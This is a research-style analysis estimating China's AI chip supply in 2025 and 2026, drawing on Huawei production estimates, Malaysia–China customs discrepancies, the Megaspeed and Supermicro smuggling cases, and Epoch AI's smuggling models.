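Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. The brokerage Bernstein and Bloomberg gave figures in between:

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
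| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | Finished chips shipped | 552,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | Finished chips | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | Chips, stage not stated | 386,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given | 910Cs only | 230,000 |
| US Commerce Department | Not split | Not split | Up to 200,000 | Production capacity | 67,000 to 154,000 |

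Confusion between dies and finished chips doesn't explain the gap between SemiAnalysis's estimate and the government's. Patel and colleagues state that their 805,000 figure is for units shipped. Even 805,000 dies would be enough for more than 400,000 910Cs, twice the government's maximum.

Epoch AI suggests a better explanation, that the government may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Most of the Ascends in SemiAnalysis's estimate contain foreign dies, foreign memory or both, so excluding them could easily remove three-quarters of the total. If Kessler meant this, both figures could be roughly right. But only SemiAnalysis's would then be useful for estimating how many chips Chinese labs could buy, because a chip with a Taiwanese die works as well as one with a Chinese die.

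Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure as far too low, mainly because SMIC had the capacity to make more dies. This argument is weaker than the evidence about foreign parts. Their article is also inconsistent about how many Ascends Huawei could have finished in 2025 with unlimited memory. It gives 1.175 million in one passage, but another passage implies nearly 1.5 million from SMIC's dies alone.

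Epoch AI's total almost matches SemiAnalysis's because Epoch AI largely adopted it, reasoning that SemiAnalysis gave more detail than the other analysts and knows the industry well. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's numbers, so the three sources provide little more than one independent estimate. The evidence for 2024 is broader. The Chinese news outlet 36kr put shipments of the 910B at about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both put them at 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000.

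Adding the two years gives Epoch AI's cumulative count of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, or about 701,000 H100e. This total of 1.25 million chips covers two years, so it isn't directly comparable with the government's 200,000, which covers one. The cumulative count also fits poorly with Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's Horinger campus, which used a figure of 907,000 910Cs as of March 2026. To reach that figure, Huawei would have had to sell 257,000 in three months, but in its study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects the company to make only about 430,000 in all of 2026. Epoch AI may simply have raised its estimate for 2025.

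### Huawei's output in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall sharply in 2026 as it ran out of foreign memory. They thought that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends, five times as many:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that China can make in volume | 750,000 |
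| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues' forecast of Chinese HBM was quite good, since 240,000 chips is close to the range they gave. Their total was wrong because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't use HBM. It has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, but Huawei intends it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less than in generating text. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than they had expected.

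Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on how many Ascends Huawei expected to ship, but the match isn't strong confirmation because Epoch AI took the number of 950PRs, half of its total, from a press report of Huawei's plans. Huawei planned to start making the 950DT in volume only late in 2026, so some of the estimated 320,000 950DT units may slip into 2027.

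DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia would take half of that year's supply. A leaked document suggests that the lab has had trouble getting Huawei chips. James describes the document, supposedly a transcript of a May 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, the 16,000 chips would add between 8,000 and 12,000 H100e to DeepSeek's compute, depending on the type, about the same as the estimate for its Blackwells.

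According to the transcript, Huawei has the capacity to make about 750,000 chips in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate. Liang may have left out the 950PR, since he was talking about training, for which that chip is poorly suited, and Epoch AI's total without it is also 750,000. Huawei may instead be making half as many chips as Epoch AI thinks.

### Smaller Chinese makers

Nine other Chinese companies had sold about 1.2 million AI chips by ChinaTalk's count, nearly as many as Huawei. But these chips are mostly much weaker, and together they provide only about 204,000 H100e:

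| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, so the total is probably too low for the end of that year. Adding Huawei's chips brings Chinese production to about 904,000 H100e. ChinaTalk gives a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

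T-Head and Kunlunxin matter most for estimates of individual labs, because their parent companies also develop AI models. If Alibaba kept most of T-Head's chips, it would have tens of thousands of H100e that estimates based on Nvidia's sales leave out. ChinaTalk does not say how many of the chips went to outside customers.

Cambricon's count should be the most reliable, since the company reports how many units it makes and sells. It sold 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s. For 2024, the annual report implies that Cambricon made about 25,000 units and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI assumes that the extra 14,000 or so were small chips, though Cambricon could also have sold some 590s from stock. The assumption is probably right, because 39,000 data-centre chips would imply an average price of about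 30,000 yuan, half the lowest market price reported in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the two years total 135,000 chips, so ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000 looks somewhat high.

### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecast that imported H200s would supply about 60% of the compute China added in 2026. This was reasonable if one expected Huawei to run short of memory. If Huawei supplied 300,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 230,000 H100e, imports of 350,000 H200s would have made up 60% of the total. In January, Beijing had agreed to more H200 imports than that.

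Neither condition held. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips and Cambricon reaches its target of 500,000, the two will add about 1 million H100e, and China would have needed 1.5 million H200s to reach 60%. The US had approved fewer than 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May. The actual share depends on how many chips Huawei makes and whether one counts the H200s in Hong Kong:

| H200s counted | Huawei makes 1.5 million | Huawei makes 750,000 |
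|---|---|---|
| On the mainland (40,000 to 110,000) | 4% to 10% | 7% to 16% |
| On the mainland and in Hong Kong | About 40% | About 54% |

The forecast comes close only if Huawei's output is at the low end and the chips in storage count as Chinese compute. Including smuggled chips and those rented abroad would reduce the H200's share further. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, so the mainland figure cannot rise much before the end of the year unless Beijing releases the stock in Hong Kong.

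## Customs and trade data

Because customs records show which borders goods crossed rather than who paid for them, they can point to chips that reached China without appearing in Nvidia's sales there. In 2024 and 2025, for instance, China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending. The difference could amount to about 100,000 smuggled AI chips, but some or all of it may have an innocent explanation.

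### Two kinds of record

Governments publish monthly import and export totals by product code. The codes that all countries share don't single out AI chips. A finished AI server falls under heading 8471, which covers computers of every kind. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that Taiwan's public data aren't broken down below the heading, so the same total covers cheap notebooks and Nvidia's most expensive servers.

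The United States uses much finer, ten-digit codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, an economics paper, used a language model to identify the codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them grew 73% from 2023 to 2025, while other imports grew 3%. But even a ten-digit code doesn't normally identify the model of a chip, which determines whether an export to China was legal.

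Counting only trade under the customs codes for chips would miss most of it. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that the US imports about 15% of the chips the world makes. World chip exports were around $800 billion in 2023, so US imports would be about $120 billion, but the US reported only $40 billion. Most of the rest presumably entered the country inside phones, computers and servers. World totals, by contrast, count some chips twice, because UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen counts as two exports.

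Shipment-level records are much more specific. They come from customs declarations for individual consignments and can include a description of the goods, their value and the names of the exporter and importer. An investigator can search them for "H100". However, only some countries' declarations are available to outsiders, and exporters choose how to describe the goods.

### Why two countries' figures differ

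A shipment from one country to another should appear in the statistics of both, as an export and as an import. Comparing the two records, a method known as mirror statistics, can expose smuggling when only one side has a reason to lie. A smuggler in Malaysia may describe AI servers as something else to avoid attention, but the buyer can declare them correctly in China, where it is legal to buy and sell the chips. China's recorded server imports from Malaysia would then exceed Malaysia's recorded server exports to China.

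The imports China records from a country rarely match the exports that country records to China, even when traders report honestly. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Customs offices can also classify the same goods differently, for example as a server in one country and as computer parts in the other.

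Two other causes matter less for servers. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but these are small compared with the price of an AI server. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but this affects only the start and end of the period.

### The gap between Malaysia and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of its research, summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI describes the gap as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is a weaker claim than saying that smuggling caused it.

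Freight costs and timing can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference, but indirect sales might. Malaysia has a large server industry. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has mass-produced server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's plant there began shipping in late 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. At $250,000 for an eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy 12,800 servers. Even with one server per rack, Super Micro's plant could produce that many in less than three months at full capacity.

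Some Malaysian-made servers could have reached China legally through Singapore or Hong Kong. They might have contained only ordinary processors, or H20s sold before that chip needed a licence.

Customs officers in Malaysia have also found direct evidence of false declarations, though from a later period. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026 officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as ordinary electronic goods. In June, officers had found 72 servers declared as computer components. Officials have not disclosed where either shipment was going, but if such a shipment reached China and the buyer declared it correctly there, it would add to the gap.

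For much of 2024 and 2025, exporters had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) reports that, as late as June 2025, Malaysia did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods. An exporter might still have lied to keep a shipment out of records that American investigators could read.

### Converting the gap into chips

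Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro smuggling case involved about 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion, or $31,250 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference corresponds to about 102,000 chips.

This assumes that the whole gap consists of servers with restricted AI chips, and that Chinese importers declared them at roughly the manufacturer's price. If importers declared what they had paid on the black market, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times as much, the same sum would cover far fewer chips. The two Malaysian seizures also imply quite different prices, assuming eight chips per server:

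| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Chips in $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers seized in June 2026 | $22,600 | 142,000 |
| Supermicro case | $31,250 | 102,000 |
| Servers seized in October 2026 | $50,400 | 63,000 |
| Supermicro case, at black-market prices | $47,000 to $62,500 | 51,000 to 68,000 |

Computing power also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in the Supermicro case were B200s, which gives an average of about 1.8 H100e per chip. The 102,000 chips would then provide about 180,000 H100e, compared with 102,000 if they were all H100s. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, and Blackwells were not on sale for most of 2024.

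A hundred thousand chips is a reasonable conversion of the gap, but the number of smuggled chips in it is probably lower, because any ordinary or H20 servers it includes reduce the count of restricted chips. The hundred thousand also can't be added to the chips in criminal cases, because the same servers may appear in both.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan, where most AI servers and their chips come from, exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366%, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month, also from Taiwanese trade data, so one of the two may have used a different definition or a revised figure.

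TrendForce also reports that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in April and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. These figures come from a post on X that cited Taiwanese government data. The label "GPUs" may be misleading, because Taiwan recorded only $61 million of computer parts going to Malaysia in March. The imports were probably mostly complete machines, some of which may have had no AI chips.

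At $31,250 per chip, $6.45 billion would buy about 206,000 chips. Data centres in Malaysia could have used many of them. Epoch AI estimates 282,000 H100e for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in early 2026, equivalent to about 113,000 B200s, which is more than half of the 206,000. The Diplomat puts investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at more than $43 billion, and Microsoft and Alibaba planned to open new ones there in 2025. Some of the imports may also have gone to Johor's server factories, which could have exported the finished servers.

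The peak in April fits either explanation. The Biden administration's worldwide licence rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have made it harder to send advanced chips to Malaysia. Legitimate data-centre operators and smugglers both had reason to bring in as many as possible before then.

To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how many of the chips stayed in Malaysia. The United States had already asked Malaysia in March to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

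### A world estimate from import records

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate how the world's AI compute is divided between countries. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, published in October 2026, combines import records from many countries with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

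The 10% agrees with Epoch AI's smuggling study, whose median estimate of 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. If 660,000 is 3% of the world total, that total is about 22 million H100e, and China's 10% would be about 2.2 million. This is close to the roughly 2 million implied by the one-third share. The match is only approximate because the explorer covers a somewhat different period.

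The explorer assigns chips to the country they are in, so a Blackwell that ByteDance rents in Johor counts toward Malaysia's share. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100e rented abroad would raise China's share from 10% to about 15%.

Import records cover chips in unknown buildings, provided that the importer declared them correctly. Estimates based on known data centres miss these chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Import records should also include smuggled chips that were declared correctly, but not those declared falsely or not at all.

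### Shipments that name a restricted chip

Investigators who search for individual shipments find far smaller amounts. In its September 2026 report, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server.

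At $30,000 per chip, the total would be about 450 chips. The real number could be quite different, because the shipments included A100s, H100s and the AD102, which is used in gaming and workstation cards. According to Tom's Hardware, some records also lacked weights or freight costs, and some had suspiciously round import values.

One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, equal to about 65% of the $13.4 million. The count depends so heavily on that day that it could have been much lower or higher if C4ADS had had slightly different records.

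Companies in Vietnam test chips, and a chip may travel to several countries for testing before it reaches a customer, so passing through Vietnam isn't suspicious in itself. The evidence of diversion is the onward shipment to Hong Kong or mainland China.

All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. That would be about 20 chips at the same price. Some of these shipments may also be among C4ADS's 50, since both groups looked at trade through Vietnam and Malaysia.

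The $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS found is only 0.4% of the gap between Malaysia's and China's statistics. Smuggling could still account for most of the gap, because C4ADS could find a shipment only if the declaration named the chip, and smugglers who expect checks will avoid naming it. The shipments are good evidence that the routes exist, but little evidence of how many chips have passed through them.

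### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Customs records are more useful for estimating volumes when an investigator can compare a company's imports with the chips at its data centres. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, including to Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that Megaspeed originated in a Chinese gaming business and describes it as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

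In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since its launch in 2023. The count came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report. But when Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips.

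Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its table of alleged diversions and estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100e, nearly as much compute as VNET's whole campus in Ulanqab. But its simulation allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouses held enough to account for the difference. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

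Megaspeed may also not have had time to install everything. One batch of Blackwells had arrived only in November 2025, though most had come more than six months earlier. Moving servers between Indonesia and Malaysia could have inflated the import count too, because the same chips might then appear in both countries' records.

The published figures for Blackwells are hard to reconcile with the total number of chips in the catalogue. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, so at least 68,000 were Blackwells and at most 68,000 were older models. Yet Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. If the 86,000 chips in the catalogue included only those few thousand, about 80,000 must have been older models, which is more than the customs records show Megaspeed importing. The catalogue may have included hardware missing from the records, in which case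 more than 60,000 Blackwells could be unaccounted for. Or the Blackwell count and the catalogue total may come from different visits.

Megaspeed's purchases may also explain much of Malaysia's import surge, which would make the surge and the missing chips partly the same evidence. The company completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. If those purchases made up more than half of the $4.6 billion and were delivered quickly, Megaspeed alone could account for a large part of the record imports in April.

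### Later evidence and the investigations

Internal documents that Reuters described in December 2026 show that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. At $31,250 per chip, this would be about 426,000 chips, three times as many as in the customs records. But the total includes customer deposits, loans and amendments to earlier contracts, and Reuters could not establish how many of the deals had gone ahead, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary.

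Two more informative entries in the documents are a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems and a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems. Both come to about $3.4 million per system, which suggests racks of 72 chips, so the 440 systems would contain about 32,000 chips. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, and the customer in some of the largest deals was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia, they would count towards the compute Alibaba can use but not towards its holdings.

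The documents do not show any hardware reaching China. However, there is some evidence of Blackwells at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. Gupta's *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center* summarises a Bloomberg report on loan documents that list a GB300 rack and a GB200 server at the site. The rack's serial number matched a model made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The loan documents don't show how the equipment got there, and one rack and one server would be a tiny fraction of the missing 50,000 chips.

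The Information made the larger allegation that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify this. The allegation concerns H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites appear to be mostly Blackwells. So even if both claims are true, they may describe mostly different chips.

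The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, after investigators asked for its sales records. The Blackwells that arrived in November 2025 may have come from a server maker's stock. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but US authorities had disclosed no charges as of 16 November 2026. Singapore is also still investigating, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

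On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence for American technology and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

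## Smuggling prosecutions and black-market reporting

When trade records suggest that chips have gone missing, criminal cases can sometimes establish where they went. By April 2026, indictments and press investigations had described about 157,000 smuggled or missing AI chips, equal to about 282,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. One defendant in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty, while US authorities had disclosed no charges over Megaspeed by mid-November 2026.

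The true total is probably larger, because some smugglers escape notice. Estimates of how much larger depend mainly on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 as restricted chips, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

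The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly say that servers worth at least $510 million reached China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. A Reuters story, AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, conflates the two figures by reporting that prosecutors alleged at least $2.5 billion of technology "was moved".

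The amount that reached China is probably somewhere in between. Epoch AI quotes a passage from the indictment which says that the company could not store or use so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. Its model therefore assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. With Epoch AI's figures of $31,250 and about 1.8 H100e per chip, the possibilities are:

| Servers that reached China | Chips | H100e |
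|---|---|---|
| $510 million, the sum prosecutors expressly give | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| $1.25 billion, the low end in Epoch AI's model | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| $2.5 billion, everything the company bought | 80,000 | 141,000 |

The first row is almost certainly too low for the whole scheme, since the group is unlikely to have shipped servers only in those few weeks. But those weeks may have been unusually busy, because a worldwide licence rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

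An FBI official said the defendants had diverted "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with either sum. $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers at $250,000 each. The Justice Department also alleges that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors, which fits the larger number better.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the third man has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial will begin in March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but he is not reported to have admitted to a particular number of chips.

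### Smaller cases

In another investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. They had "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Most of those chips never reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth did. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that the authorities had stopped roughly $100 million more. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that it believes reached China. Dividing the $50 million by that count gives about $28,000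 per chip, a plausible price. At the same price, the full $160 million would give 5,700 chips, overstating the number that reached China more than threefold.

Two other sums in the Hao Global case are easy to confuse with the $50 million that arrived. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the wider enforcement operation.

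In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a sham property company shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing ten H100 supercomputers and the other 50 H200s.

Some large smuggling cases add nothing to China's compute. Gerut describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 600 servers with restricted chips in 2023, and then another 500. At eight chips per server, the two orders would have totaled 8,800 chips, but both deals fell through. Epoch AI rightly leaves out attempts known to have failed.

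One case is too recent to be in Epoch AI's count. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, and charged him with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the chips included A100s and H100s, and that one order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. With eight chips per server, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, but including A100s would raise the number of chips and lower the total computing power.

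| Case | Chip types | Value | Chips that reached China | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | H100, H200, B200 | $2.5 billion bought | 16,000 to 80,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant absent |
| Hao Global | H100, H200 | $160 million bought or sought | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |
| Florida property company | A100 | Not given | 400 | Alleged |
| Lui | A100, H100 | Over $300 million | About 8,500 if all H100s | Charged |

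### Who received the chips

Court papers seldom name the lab that received the chips. The Justice Department's statement on Supermicro refers only to "customers in China", and its statement on Operation Gatekeeper only to "a China-based AI technology company". An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

Prosecutors have little reason to be more specific about who bought the chips. To convict an exporter, they have to show that he knowingly sent restricted chips to China without a licence, and it doesn't matter whether the buyer was a famous lab or a reseller.

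In May 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the buyer of Supermicro's servers was OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that Alibaba was among the end customers. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with OBON, Supermicro or the brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

An estimator therefore can't add a definite number to Alibaba's holdings. The number is zero if the denial is true, but could be anything up to 141,000 H100e if Bloomberg is right. That upper limit is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei. The top of the range is unlikely, because Bloomberg reported that there were several customers.

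The Justice Department does not mention DeepSeek in its statements on these cases, so the statements are not evidence for or against the claim that the lab trained on smuggled Blackwells.

Some smuggled chips probably never reached an AI lab at all. One of the largest buyers in press reports was an electrical appliance company.

### Sellers inside China

Selling restricted chips is legal in mainland China, so many sellers advertise openly and some talk to journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling them and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Many of the sellers may appear in both reports.

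The largest deals have been much bigger. Epoch AI's case list includes three sellers, under the names in the original reports, whose H100 orders each exceeded $100 million:

| Seller | Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | $51,500 |
| "William" | 2,400 | Not given | $120 million | $50,000 |
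| "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | $47,900 |

Sellers other than these three may also have made deals worth over $100 million. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a House committee that participants in eight networks had each given The Information evidence of deals that large. But Epoch AI's list, which also draws on The Information's reporting, includes only these three sellers at that level.

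Resale prices are fairly consistent, at around $50,000 per H100. The manufacturer's prices are lower and vary more, from $25,000 to $37,500. When a report gives only a dollar total, an estimator therefore has to know which price it reflects to convert it into a number of chips. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China during the three months in 2025 when Nvidia could not sell the H20 there. Epoch AI converts this into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, and assumes that 55% were B200s.

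That implies about $42,000 per chip, less than H100s alone had sold for a year earlier, even though the B200 is much more powerful. Prices may have fallen, but at $50,000 per chip, the same $1 billion would have bought only 20,000 chips.

The "William" order also shows why an inspection can miss smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain that the broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia and rented data-centre space there so that visiting Nvidia staff would see the chips installed. The chips went to China some weeks later.

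### Multiplying vendors by volume

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used such reports to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. They divided smuggling into two pathways and estimated the factors in each pathway, including the number of vendors and how many chips each vendor sold in a year. They then weighted the pathways by probability and arrived at a median of 140,000 chips, though they thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

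Epoch AI later adopted similar ranges: 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range in terms of ratios gives a simple version of the calculation:

75 vendors × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips

Better evidence on the number of vendors would narrow the result only a little, since the estimate of 75 is within a factor of two of both ends of its range, while the average volume could be off by a factor of nearly eight in either direction. Journalists can count shops, but they mostly have to rely on sellers' claims about how much they sell, and sellers may exaggerate to attract customers.

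Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If all the listings were like these, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is the basis for their remark that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. That stock fits an annual figure of 140,000 less well than it seems to. Grunewald and Fist report that buyers in 2024 waited only weeks for smuggled chips, and sellers who really had 100,000 in stock and delivered that quickly could have sold several times as many in a year. More likely, some listings were fake, several sellers advertised the same chips, or sellers listed chips that they would look for only once they had a customer. Grunewald and Fist themselves treat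 the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

Their estimate has risen as reporting has improved. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median is 11 times as high.

### Epoch AI's two models

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated smuggling through the end of 2025 with two models. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the second with chips on sale in China. Since nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, the two estimates should be roughly equal.

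The diversion model starts with the listed cases, which total 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may have gone elsewhere. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount for reporting errors, with a median of 20%. Finally, it divides what remains by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have uncovered. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

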